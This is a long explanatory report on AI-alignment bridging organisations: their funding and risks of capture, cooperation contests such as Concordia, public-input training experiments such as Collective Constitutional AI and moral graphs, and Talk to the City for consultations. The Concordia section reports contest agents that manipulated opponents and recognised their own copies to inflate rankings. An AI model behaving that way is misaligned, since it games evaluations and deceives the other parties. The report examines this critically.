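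The programme does fund economic theory. One grant supports Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues, who study mechanism design and information design. Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a good outcome, as a well-designed auction leads bidders to reveal what an item is worth to them. Information design is the study of who should know what, and when. For example, an employer who announces every inspection in advance will get less effort than one who keeps the dates secret.

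Bergemann, Morris and their colleagues are applying these tools to AI systems. One part of the project models how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. The other concerns memory. Contract theory was developed for people, and a company cannot make an employee forget a conversation, but designers can decide what an AI system remembers. For instance, a shopping agent that had forgotten its owner's maximum price could not be tricked into revealing it to a seller.

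If a government programme of this size will fund economists to work on alignment, with AI companies sharing the cost, a small bridging non-profit adds less by introducing economists to those companies. But work on institutions may still need other funders. The other two projects that the institute highlighted are technical, and a historian's study of how ministries lose their purpose is harder to fit into an alignment programme than an economist's mathematical model of incentives.

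Company money reaches researchers less directly here than in OpenAI's own programme. The AI Security Institute describes no role for the contributors in choosing projects, and a professor with a grant does not have to ask OpenAI to renew it. The institute is in a more awkward position, because it also tests models from some of the contributing companies. It depends on ministers too. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and gave it a stronger focus on crime and national security. If the next government has different priorities, the programme may have to change.

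### The capture argument

Critics of company-funded research worry about capture, in which an organisation's agenda or conclusions shift towards the interests of those who fund or support it. This can happen without anyone giving an order. Suppose a non-profit that gets half its money from AI companies has enough staff for one new study, either on chatbots in schools or on whether governments should break up the largest AI companies. The staff expect the second subject to annoy their funders, so they choose the first, for which they can also give good reasons. The companies have not edited any report and may not know there was a choice, so the only sign of capture is that the second study was never done.

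The best-known complaint about a bridging organisation came from Access Now, a group that campaigns for human rights online and resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. In its resignation letter, Access Now said it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically, and that civil society groups had a shrinking role in the Partnership. Their policy positions had also diverged, because Access Now wanted to ban uses of facial recognition that allowed mass surveillance.

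The Partnership on AI responds to worries about company power by saying that it makes its own decisions, to which partners contribute collectively but which none can dictate. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that companies write the Partnership's conclusions. But Access Now's main complaint was that the companies were not changing, and a rule that stops Microsoft from dictating to the Partnership does not oblige Microsoft to follow the Partnership's advice.

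The resignation is therefore better evidence of weak influence than of capture, though the two can be connected, because an organisation that needs companies to stay may prefer advice they can easily accept. The resignation also reflects only one member's judgement. Many other civil society groups stayed, perhaps some because they found the work useful and others because membership costs a non-profit little.

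In Guston's account, either side's power to withdraw keeps a boundary organisation balanced, but in the Partnership's case the two threats are unequal, even though the two sides have equal seats on the board. The Partnership lost some credibility but little or no money when Access Now left. If several large companies left, it would lose money and much of its purpose, since its recommendations are meant for them.

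The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, says that its donors' priorities guide its assessors, although assessors may support other work. Its stated concern is the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life. An applicant who studies how markets fail ordinary people therefore has a reason to emphasise catastrophe, even if she mainly cares about wages or rent. That could draw attention away from smaller harms that are already happening.

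Capture by donors is hard to tell from an honest change of mind, as at the AI Objectives Institute. Its later mission statement is friendlier towards markets, which could reflect the influence of wealthy donors, but nothing in the grant records connects the new wording to any of them. Eckersley had himself regretted the early emphasis on market failures, and the institute's leaders have changed since then. Funders also tend to choose groups that already share their views, so a group may agree with its funders without having changed its position to suit them.

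Each way of raising money makes an organisation dependent on someone. The Cooperative AI Foundation depends most on whether one donor renews its funding, and the AI Objectives Institute on a panel's changing interests and one rich man's wishes. The Partnership on AI has more donors but must keep companies involved. Mixing sources would limit the damage any one of them could do, but only if they were independent of one another. Two grants from differently named funders offer less protection if both trace back to Tallinn.

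### What the accounts leave out

Much of what companies give these organisations is in kind, such as their employees' time. According to the Partnership on AI's *Annual report 24* (2025), the organisation brought together more than 1,000 experts in 2024 through forums, workshops and online meetings. Its tax return for that year puts the value of donated services at zero. If each expert had given one day's work worth $1,000, the total would have been $1 million, or about 12% of the Partnership's spending. The zero may be correct, since accounting rules leave out many kinds of volunteer work, but the accounts still understate how much the Partnership relies on other organisations' employees.

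The Cooperative AI Foundation used senior researchers as unpaid reviewers of grant applications and recorded no value for their time in its accounts. Employees of AI companies helped write its report on multi-agent risks, and any wages their employers paid them while they worked on it are not recorded as a donation. The AI Objectives Institute has relied on volunteers from leading AI labs, and their employers could end that help by giving them more work or forbidding outside projects.

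For some research, access to models matters even more than funding. A developer can let outsiders test a model before its release, give them free use of it, or show them records of how it behaves with real users. This access may cost the developer little, but a university might be unable to buy it at any price. It may not appear in the accounts, and the developer can usually withdraw it without explanation.

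Financial records show dependence on donors better than dependence on companies. An organisation could refuse all company money and still need a developer's help to finish a study. To judge how freely it can criticise that developer, a reader would need to know who lent staff, who provided access to models, and whether anyone outside the organisation could see the results before publication.

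## Experiments and contests on cooperation and public values

Three of the bridging organisations have used models or software from AI companies to run experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation has paid for contests in which researchers build AI agents and test how well they cooperate. The Collective Intelligence Project and the Meaning Alignment Institute have asked samples of Americans how an AI system should behave, and have tried to put the answers into a form that developers can use to train models. Most of this work dates from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since replaced those models with much stronger ones.

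### The Melting Pot contest

An agent may look cooperative only because it has trained with the same partners. For example, a driving program trained only with copies of itself may always clear the way for an ambulance among those copies, but fail to do so when another driver pulls to the other side. Melting Pot, a set of simulated worlds from Google DeepMind, tests for this weakness by placing agents with partners they have never encountered.

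The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Dylan Hadfield-Menell, by then at MIT, $134,175 to run a contest based on Melting Pot at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. The agents learned by trial and error and did not use language. Scenarios written for the contest tested whether they could coordinate, bargain, and make and enforce commitments. The foundation counted 672 submissions from 117 teams, which competed for $10,000 in prizes. *Melting Pot Contest*, the paper on the results, counts over 600 participants in more than 100 teams and reports that several entries outperformed the established baselines.

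These counts are a better measure of interest in the subject than of progress on it. The contest attracted researchers cheaply, at a little over $1,100 of grant money per team. It also established a method that many of the same people applied in 2024 to agents built on language models.

### How the Concordia contest worked

The Concordia contest took its name from Google DeepMind's software for simulating social situations in text. A simulation resembles a tabletop role-playing game. Each agent writes in ordinary English what it is trying to do, and a language model acting as Game Master decides what happens and tells the agents what they can see. The contest used five mixed-motive settings.

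| Setting | Situation | Temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Reality show | Contestants talk, then play short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | Breaking a promise can pay |
| Pub coordination | Friends choose where to meet, and a pub may close without warning | Each has a favourite pub |
| Haggling | Fruit merchants bargain over several rounds | Holding out for a better price can lose the deal |
| Labour action | Workers decide each day whether to strike | Whoever keeps working is paid while the others strike |
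| State formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Each would like the other to bear the cost |

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, 197 people took part and made 878 submission attempts. Teams could submit a new version every day during the two months of development, so the attempts include many drafts of the same agents. Only 25 teams entered an agent for the final evaluation.

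*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's design and analyses the results. Every agent ran on the same small language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so a rich team could not win by buying a better one. The teams wrote only the code around the model, which determined what the agent remembered, what questions it asked itself and how it chose an action.

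The organisers tested each agent in two kinds of group. When the agent was a "resident", its copies made up most of the group and a few strangers joined them. This shows whether a cooperative group can hold together when someone tries to exploit it. When the agent was a "visitor", most of the group were strangers, which shows whether it can learn other people's customs. For example, a visitor that insists on splitting every bill equally may be fair but still cause trouble among friends who take turns paying.

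The final evaluation used 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen, with different times, places, characters and partners. The organisers compared this with the usual machine learning practice of testing a system on examples that were not in its training data.

The organisers used an agent's own success as a measure of cooperation. They assumed that, in the settings they built, an agent could do well only by finding gains that others shared, and they decided in advance which actions counted as cooperative. This let them score agents without weighing one player's welfare against another's, but it left out the views of people outside the cooperating group. In the labour setting, a strike that holds is cooperation among the workers, but the boss might call it collusion, just as drivers would object to two petrol stations that had learned to keep prices high.

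### How well the agents generalised

Fifteen of the 25 final entries ranked above the organisers' best baseline, a preset agent called the "rational agent", but many of the margins were small. When Smith and colleagues allowed for chance, only five entries were significantly better than the baseline, and most were either similar to it or significantly worse.

The average score was 0.43, on a scale from 0 for the lowest possible score in a scenario to 1 for the highest. Results varied a lot, and the average in one scenario was close to 0.9. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the development scenarios than in the final evaluation. They may have tuned their agents to the scenarios they could see, a problem the hidden scenarios were meant to detect.

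The order also changed when the best agents played each other. The organisers ranked entries with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. MegaMind, which switched between several "expert" personalities depending on its opponents, led the main evaluation. Its rating was 111 points above the baseline's, which under the usual formula means beating it about 65% of the time. In the final, five entries and the baseline played together, and MegaMind came last on Elo and fourth under three other ranking methods.

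Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University, won with an agent that had ranked fourth before the final. The agent looked for common ground among the other players while tracking its own expected profit. The top agent in the first set of results did badly against stronger opponents, so those results alone would have been a poor basis for a company choosing an agent.

Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each setting with the skills it seemed to require. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower where the labels included persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues concluded that agents were weak at these skills. The evidence for any single skill is weaker than it looks, because there were only five settings. Persuasion applied to every setting except haggling. Following conventions applied only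 to the reality show, so it is hard to tell whether agents were bad at following conventions or did badly in that setting for other reasons.

Some transcripts also show that agreement can lead to a bad outcome. In one haggling scene, a merchant says she paid two coins each for some bruised apples, then offers them for one and a half, and then for one and a quarter. A language model's summary of the scene praised her adaptability and cooperative intent. She may have been bluffing about what she paid, but if she wasn't, she was offering to sell at a loss.

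The biggest limitation is the model, Gemma 2, which was small even in 2024 and sometimes produced text unrelated to the game. Smith and colleagues attributed many of the failures to the model, including selfish choices and agents that lost track of their goals. The scores therefore show what small models could do at the time and are not a sound basis for predicting how a current agent would behave. The finding that an agent's ranking depends on which other agents it is tested with seems more likely to last, because it concerns the method of testing as well as the model.

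Google DeepMind released a second version of the Concordia software in August 2025. The foundation's newer research has also moved from comparing agents to comparing the rules under which they interact. Emanuel Tewolde, one of the foundation's PhD fellows and a participant in the Concordia contest, introduced CoopEval in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, published in September 2026. CoopEval is a framework for testing which mechanisms sustain cooperation among language-model agents in social dilemmas. His work is closer to economics because it concerns the design of rules more than the character of the agents.

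### When a prize rewards spite

Contests in cooperation are awkward because somebody has to win. The Cooperative AI Foundation's July 2026 post *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* discusses how to reward the results of these contests.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, awarding a prize to whichever of the two agents finishes ahead turns a game with shared gains into one of pure conflict. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both produce a tie, so the gains from cooperating no longer matter. With the payoffs used earlier, defecting against a cooperator produces a lead of 2.

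Adding up points over many opponents weakens this incentive. In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and a strategy called tit for tat won both. It cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, so it can never finish ahead of the partner it is playing. It won because it earned decent scores with many different partners, while more aggressive strategies lowered each other's scores.

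The Concordia organisers told entrants that they wanted cooperation, but as a proxy for it they ranked agents by Elo ratings, which depend on relative results. Some entrants aimed for a high ranking. At least one team responded to the rating system by building an agent that manipulated opponents by echoing and altering what they had said they would do, and described the contest as a "zero-sum competitive environment". Two other teams taught their agents to recognise copies of themselves, which could raise an agent's score as a resident without making it any better with strangers, although these two agents finished only 20th and 23rd of 26.

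### From public votes to training principles

The organisers of contests like these define good behaviour themselves, but in 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public to define it. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They believed it was the first to train a language model on principles collected from the public.

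The experiment built on Constitutional AI, an Anthropic training method in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. A model compares pairs of possible answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and training steers the model towards answers like the ones it picked. The experiment replaced the standard constitution, which Anthropic's staff had put together, with one from the public and changed nothing else.

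A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding any. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

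The researchers screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. They thought the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But this also suggests the filter could have excluded up to two in five adults, even though AI systems would affect them too.

Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and irrelevant statements, which left 275. One statement they removed as irrelevant was that the AI should report illegal activity. A chatbot in 2023 had no means of doing so, but an AI agent with access to email does, so the public's view on that question would matter now.

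To choose among the 275, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. A statement's score is the share of the first group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the second group that agrees:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Suppose group A has 708 members and group B has 386, as in the experiment, and they vote on two invented statements.

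| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone agrees | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98% | 70% | 88% | 0.69 | Rejected |
| Second | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Accepted |

The first statement is more popular overall but loses because the smaller group supports it less. The standard constitution contained 95 separate ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, which set the cut-off at 0.723. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response.

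*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) treats the experiment as a step towards more democratic alignment, but objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly addresses this objection, since the larger group could not outvote the smaller one, but it protects only the groups that the software finds. Disabled people, for example, may be spread across both groups, and a statement that nearly all of them opposed could still score well. The public constitution happened to include a principle on being accessible to people with disabilities, but the scoring method did not guarantee this.

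### How the public's model compared with the standard one

Anthropic trained two models with the same data, settings and random seed, so only their constitutions differed. This is a much cleaner comparison than an outsider could have made by studying released products. About half the concepts appeared in both constitutions. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

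| Measure | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge questions answered correctly | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics problems solved | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo rating from human raters | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo rating from human raters | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias, across nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

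The first three rows show no real difference, so training on the public's principles did not make the model less capable. The difference in bias is the most encouraging result, and it was especially large for disability. The standard model did slightly better on harmlessness. Huang and colleagues described the models as equivalent, but they also reported that this 22-point gap was only just statistically significant. The gap is small in practice, since raters would prefer the standard model about 53% of the time.

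The researchers also compared each model's answers with American opinion surveys. The public's model was less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, than the standard model was, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues thought this was because it more often declined to give an opinion. The public had asked for an impartial assistant, and a model that follows that request can match the public's own opinions less well.

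None of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution. Huang and colleagues gave examples of answers that fit the principles. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. But Huang's team had written some of the prompts to bring out differences between the models. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that researchers had not yet investigated how far a model trained on a constitution follows any specific principle.

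The constitution also had no rule for resolving conflicts between its principles. Participants voted on each statement separately, so they could support both free speech and protection from offensive content without choosing between them. The researchers left such choices to the model. They reported little disagreement and took this as a sign that public input could transcend partisan divides, but disagreement may have been low partly because participants had to give up little by agreeing.

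### How an interview becomes a moral graph

The Meaning Alignment Institute's founders thought this way of collecting values produced slogans. Their example was a principle from the public constitution, "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", which everyone can support because it rules out almost nothing. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tested an alternative on 500 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation. The alternative was an early attempt at what the institute later called a thick model of value.

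Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot. The first came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose 10-year-old refused to do his homework, and the last asked what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used at the US Capitol. The participants then went through a process that took about 15 minutes:

1. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 asked the participant what an AI system should consider when it answers the question.
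2. If the participant replied with a rule or slogan, the chatbot asked what good thing the rule protects. It could also ask about a personal experience or someone the participant admired.
3. The chatbot tried to separate what the participant cares about from what is only a means to an end. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend will check that it is open, but what she values is a place quiet enough to talk.
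4. The chatbot wrote a "values card", with a title and a short list of things to pay attention to. The participant could edit it.
5. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from living by one value to living by another. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser, with "not sure" as an option.

The researchers counted one value as wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one, either because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or because it balances the old one against something else. Where a majority agreed that a change was a gain in wisdom, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The values and arrows together form the moral graph.

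### A graph of three values

To illustrate the ranking with an invented example based on the homework question, suppose participants have produced three values for advising the parent: setting firm rules, finding out why the boy avoids the work, and helping him care about learning. Ten people judge each story.

| Story: the parent moves from | To | Called it wiser | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm rules | Finding the reason | 8 of 10 | Yes |
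| Finding the reason | Caring about learning | 7 of 10 | Yes |
| Firm rules | Caring about learning | 5 of 10 | No |

Klingefjord and colleagues ranked values with PageRank, the method Google's founders invented for ranking web pages. Imagine someone wandering around the graph. At each step she follows an arrow with probability 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a value at random. If there is no arrow to follow, she always jumps at random. A value's score is the share of time she spends there. Let a be the score for firm rules, b for finding the reason and c for caring about learning. Every value receives the same amount t from random jumps, so

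t = 0.15/3 + 0.85c/3

a = t, b = t + 0.85a, c = t + 0.85b

Since the scores must add up to 1, a is about 0.18, b is 0.34 and c is 0.47. Caring about learning has the highest score, although finding the reason got more votes in its comparison with firm rules. Support passes along the arrows, so votes for finding the reason over firm rules also raise the score of caring about learning, which others judged even wiser.

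Klingefjord and colleagues compare this with filling an unusual job. A worldwide vote would probably pick someone famous, but if everyone named the best person they knew for the job, and those people did the same, the chain might lead to an expert.

The method's main risk is its assumption that if B is wiser than A and C is wiser than B, then C is wiser than A. In this example, people split evenly when they compared firm rules directly with caring about learning, yet the final ranking puts the two far apart. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption needs more research. If the judgements form a circle, the method produces no winner. The researchers found one small circle in their data and left its arrows out.

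### What the participants thought

The real graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. About 97% of participants reached a finished values card, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well, and 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. For the question about fairness, the researchers showed each person their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise. Agreement from people whose value had "lost" is impressive, since losing voters in an election are often much less content. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% gained respect for the other participants.

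The researchers also repeated the public-input stage of Collective Constitutional AI with a similar sample and ran another Polis exercise on the abortion question. Participants rated the moral graph higher on every question about legitimacy. This supports the institute's approach, but the institute ran the comparison itself. People may also prefer a long conversation about themselves to voting on a list of statements, regardless of how researchers use the results.

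High ratings do not show that the graph resolved the disagreement about abortion. A participant might be happy with a card about helping a girl find wise mentors and still believe abortion should be illegal. The interview turned his attention from the law to how someone should give advice. That is useful for a company deciding how its chatbot should answer, but much less useful for a legislature.

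The evidence that the method finds expertise is suggestive but thin, because it concerns a single value on a single question. The researchers identified 60 conversations in which a woman said she had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in them was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22%, or about 13 conversations. As more judgements came in, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly under a simple count of votes.

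The arrows also rest on few opinions. If 500 people judged three stories each, about 1,500 judgements covered the 100 arrows and all the proposed arrows that failed, so each arrow had at most 15 judges on average. GPT-4 conducted the interviews and wrote the cards, and it wrote the stories to make each change seem plausible. Klingefjord and colleagues recognise that a convincing story might sway people, and that they do not know by how much. A simple check would be to write stories with the changes reversed and see whether participants found those wise too.

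When the study was published, nobody had trained a model on the graph, though the institute was working on doing so with a larger graph. The study tested only a way of collecting values, whereas Collective Constitutional AI also trained a model and compared it with a control.

### Who supplied what

| Study | From companies | Money | From universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot contest, 2023 | Google DeepMind's simulated worlds | Cooperative AI Foundation grant | A project leader at MIT |
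| Concordia contest, 2024 | Google DeepMind's software, Google's model | Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind | Researchers at Oxford, Cambridge, MIT, Berkeley and elsewhere |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic's models and training, five of seven authors | No outside funder acknowledged | No authors; published work on deliberation |
| Moral graph, 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-4, one author's working time | OpenAI's grant programme | No authors; philosophy by Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang |

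The contests come closest to the kind of joint work that bridging organisations promise. The Concordia paper has 18 main authors, of whom eight listed Google or Google DeepMind as an employer and most of the others worked at universities. As a sponsor, Google DeepMind provided $33,000 of computing support for contestants, but 14 of the 20 teams that answered a survey said that a lack of computing power had held them back. The partnership continued on a larger scale in June 2026, when the Cooperative AI Foundation launched a $10 million funding call with Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA.

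The two studies of public values borrowed ideas from academics but had no university researchers among their authors. Ryan Lowe did most of his work on the moral graph study while he was a researcher at OpenAI. Both studies connected a company with a non-profit more than with a university.

Only Collective Constitutional AI gave outsiders access they could not easily have obtained elsewhere. The Collective Intelligence Project needed Anthropic to train two matching versions of an Anthropic model, whereas anyone can download Gemma 2 and any customer could pay to use GPT-4. The study with the deepest access also had the largest share of company authors, and Anthropic was assessing its own models.

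### From the laboratory to real institutions

In each of these experiments, the organisers set rules that the participants could not change. Real institutions rarely have such fixed rules. The boss in the Concordia labour setting can cut wages, but he cannot hire a new workforce, move the factory abroad or ask the government to restrict strikes. A workers' agreement that survives in the simulation might collapse if he had those options.

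The participants in the public-values studies also had little at stake, and because neither company had promised to use the results in a product, nobody had much reason to manipulate them. If a vote on Polis decided how a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users discussed abortion, campaign groups would recruit voters and tell them what to write. Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether people who begin with slogans can still express a value they recognise as their own, but left sophisticated bad actors for later work, whereas a court or an electoral commission has to plan for them from the start.

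A skill that improves an agent's score in a contest can do harm elsewhere. The best Concordia agents stood out mainly for their persuasiveness, which helped them bring others into an agreement, but a seller could use the same skill to mislead a customer. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists properties that may help predict how agents will interact. It does not call them good or bad, because that depends on an agent's other properties and on where it is deployed. It adds that companies have strong financial reasons to build some of these properties into their agents, and that regulators may have little chance of limiting them.

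Researchers can bring some of these conditions into a study. *Recent Grants Awarded by the Cooperative AI Foundation* (Tilli and Eddington, 2025) describes a project that will test an AI-assisted method of negotiation, first with ordinary people in invented scenarios and then with teams of frontline negotiators. Professional negotiators answer to organisations that may reject what they have agreed, and they know how the other side behaves under pressure. But the researchers would still have to follow the agreements for months or years to find out whether the parties kept them.

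## Use in public consultation and government

A government that asks the public an open question may get more answers than its officials can read. Opinion polls avoid this by offering fixed answers, which lets the pollster frame the issue, and focus groups avoid it by inviting only a few people. The AI Objectives Institute built Talk to the City, which uses a language model to read the answers, and organisations in Taiwan and the United States have tried it. The Collective Intelligence Project has worked more on finding people to ask, first through a series of consultations called alignment assemblies and then through an international survey called Global Dialogues.

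### How Talk to the City turns answers into a report

Turan and McKenzie (2024), in *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?*, described the software and three trials of it. Both of them have led the institute, so theirs is the developer's account. The version they used relied on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked in five steps:

1. The organisers collect what people have said, as written answers or as transcripts of interviews and meetings.
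2. The language model reads all the text and drafts a list of topics and subtopics.
3. The model goes through each person's words, picks out the main claims, and files each claim under a subtopic with the passage it came from.
4. The model compares the claims within each subtopic and merges those that mean the same, keeping the original passages.
5. The software sorts the topics by number of claims and produces a web page with charts and summaries. A reader can move from a summary to the claims behind it and then to the quotations. If the organisers filmed the interviews, one click plays the moment when the person made the point.

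In a 2023 meeting with Taiwanese officials, Turan demonstrated an earlier version, which first extracted claims and then grouped those with similar meanings. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' transcript, *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, the model named each group based on what its claims shared and how they differed from those in other groups. Turan said that without the comparison between groups, every name would probably be about the internet and AI.

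The links to quotations are the main protection against a bad summary, because readers can check the summary against them. They help less when a summary leaves something out, since a reader would have to go through the full transcripts to notice.

The order of the topics can also mislead. Suppose a town asks six people about its late-night buses. A woman who lives beside the terminus makes three claims, that the engines idle, the doors beep and the drivers shout. The other five make one claim each.

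| Topic | Claims | Share of claims | People | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at the terminus | 3 | 37.5% | 1 | 16.7% |
| Later buses | 2 | 25% | 2 | 33.3% |
| Lower fares | 2 | 25% | 2 | 33.3% |
| Safety at stops | 1 | 12.5% | 1 | 16.7% |

The report would list noise first, although only one person in six mentioned it. A councillor who took the order as a ranking of public support would address noise before adding later buses, which twice as many people mentioned.

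Merging can distort the order in the opposite direction. If the two people who want later buses make the same point, the software merges their claims, and if it counts the merged claim only once, the topic looks smaller because they agree. A topic can also contain claims for and against the same idea, so even the number of people who mention the topic doesn't measure support for the idea.

Counting people would still be better than counting claims, but the software would have to link each claim to its speaker. Turan told the officials that it did not yet distinguish between speakers in a recording. To measure support, organisers need a vote, which Polis provides. Turan and McKenzie recommend using votes to show how many people agree and summaries to show why.

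### Where organisations have used it

| Use | Who ran it | Who took part | Product | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation on generative AI, 2023 | Taiwan's digital ministry and the Collective Intelligence Project | Public, including workshops in Taipei and Tainan | Report in English and Mandarin | The ministry used workshop transcripts to train a language model |
| AI Assembly, 2023 | Taiwan AI Academy | More than 400 people in five workshops | Report on over 2,000 opinions | No decision reported |
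| Heal Michigan, 2023–24 | Silent Cry, a non-profit | 12 people | Report with video clips | Turan said members of Congress had received it |
| Governance trial, by 2024 | Mina Foundation | Fewer than half of the members | Confidential report | Full process still in development |

Taiwan had already consulted people online. The vTaiwan project, which began in 2014, used Polis to find common ground between taxi drivers and Uber passengers on how to regulate ride-sharing. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time of the 2023 meeting, wanted any community to be able to run such a consultation as easily as people use Google Forms, without much technical help.

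The ministry's transcript contains the clearest example of an authority using public input. Tang told Turan that the ministry had held two face-to-face workshops on generative AI and was using the workshop transcripts to train TAIDE, a language model backed by Taiwan's government. The ministry was following Anthropic's Constitutional AI method. Tang described the training as under way, so it is unclear how much the public's views changed the model's answers.

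Talk to the City seems to have played little part in that use. The software had no easy way to import the ministry's videos, and Tang said that preparing the transcripts took a lot of careful human reading and summarising. The AI Objectives Institute separately turned data from the consultation into a report available in English and Mandarin, according to its product page, *Talk to the City*. The page also describes a report for Recursive Public, a project on priorities for AI deployment, that let readers filter arguments by how much agreement each had received on Polis.

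Tang also proposed that the ministry first try the software on its own staff's discussions, so that officials would understand its risks and limits before using it to consult the public. Tang thought the software would be "a glorified focus group" unless it found "cruxes", the points a disagreement depends on.

The AI Assembly was a larger exercise, with five workshops on language models, medical data, data sharing, education and web3 (internet services built on blockchains). The organisers interviewed experts to choose the questions and gave participants material to read beforehand. One workshop used small groups, and another used a "fishbowl", in which people choose during the discussion whether to join a small panel or stay in the audience.

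The organisers transcribed the discussions and anonymised the contributions. They collected about five opinions per participant, so a few talkative people could have dominated a topic without readers of the report knowing. People who volunteer to discuss web3 are also probably more interested in technology than most Taiwanese.

The report picked up themes that the organisers had not planned for. For instance, it had a category for society and culture, which had come up in several workshops. Several people who had used other consultation software were interviewed by the ministry and the institute, and these interviewees agreed that the report gave more context and nuance. One of them, from Taiwan's civic technology community, thought Polis was closer to a traditional poll.

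Turan and McKenzie conclude that the project improved understanding and brought more voices into the process, but they don't describe any decision that it changed. A better summary of a public hearing does not oblige anyone to act on it, and they say that Taiwan's traditional hearings, though relatively open, tend to have little effect on policy.

Heal Michigan had the more modest aim of giving campaigners something to show lawmakers. Silent Cry, which supports former prisoners and their families, helped collect about eight hours of video interviews with 12 participants, ten of whom had been in prison. Turan told the Taiwanese officials that members of Congress had received the report, and counted this as a success because campaigners and lawmakers now had a shared document to discuss. That is a reasonable measure for a campaign, but it does not show that any lawmaker changed position.

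A political candidate has a stronger reason to listen to participants, because they can vote. In Tokyo's 2024 election for governor, the software engineer Takahiro Anno used Talk to the City to sort voters' comments while revising his manifesto. He came fifth, so he could not carry it out as governor.

The Mina Foundation, which oversees a blockchain project, planned to let its members decide on proposals by vote. Members would explain their votes, and Talk to the City would summarise the explanations. A near-unanimous yes would approve a proposal, a near-unanimous no would reject it, and a split vote would send it to a committee of experts for revision. Members of organisations like Mina typically have influence in proportion to the digital tokens they own, but a government could tie its decisions to votes in the same way without adopting that rule.

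Participation at Mina was also poor. Fewer than half of the members responded to the trial, and many voted without giving a reason, so the software had little to summarise. People answering a survey in a chat channel may be less motivated to explain their views at length than former prisoners who hope to change the law.

### Errors, omissions and the choice of instructions

The software saves organisers a lot of time, though whether that is worthwhile depends on how often it makes mistakes. A speaker in a talk archived on SayIt, a collection of transcripts, said that senior researchers used to need about a month to find the groups of opinion, the divisions between them and the statements that might bridge them.

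The most thorough check was in Heal Michigan, where the institute asked each participant to review the claims GPT-4 had drawn from their interview.

| Result of the review | Claims | Share of all 529 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as inaccurate | 7 | 1.3% |
| Flagged as filed under the wrong topic | 4 | 0.8% |
| Removed as duplicates or for other reasons | 15 | 2.8% |
| Total flagged | 26 | 4.9% |

The reviewers found no claims that the model had invented. Half of the participants flagged none of their claims, though one flagged 13.5%. This is a good result for a 2023 model. Asking people whether a summary represents them is a sensible test, and most consultations don't do it.

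However, Turan and McKenzie cite the 5% error rate as evidence that language models can summarise large discussions with reasonable accuracy. The test involved 12 people who talked mostly about their own lives and communities. GPT-4 was more likely to merge different ideas when summarising the much larger AI Assembly. One participant asked whether smart wheelchairs would mean fewer hospital visits by patients, and another asked whether technology would mean fewer people accompanying patients to hospital. The model combined these into a claim that technology might reduce visits by caregivers. The difference would matter to a hospital planning its transport or a charity worried about lonely patients.

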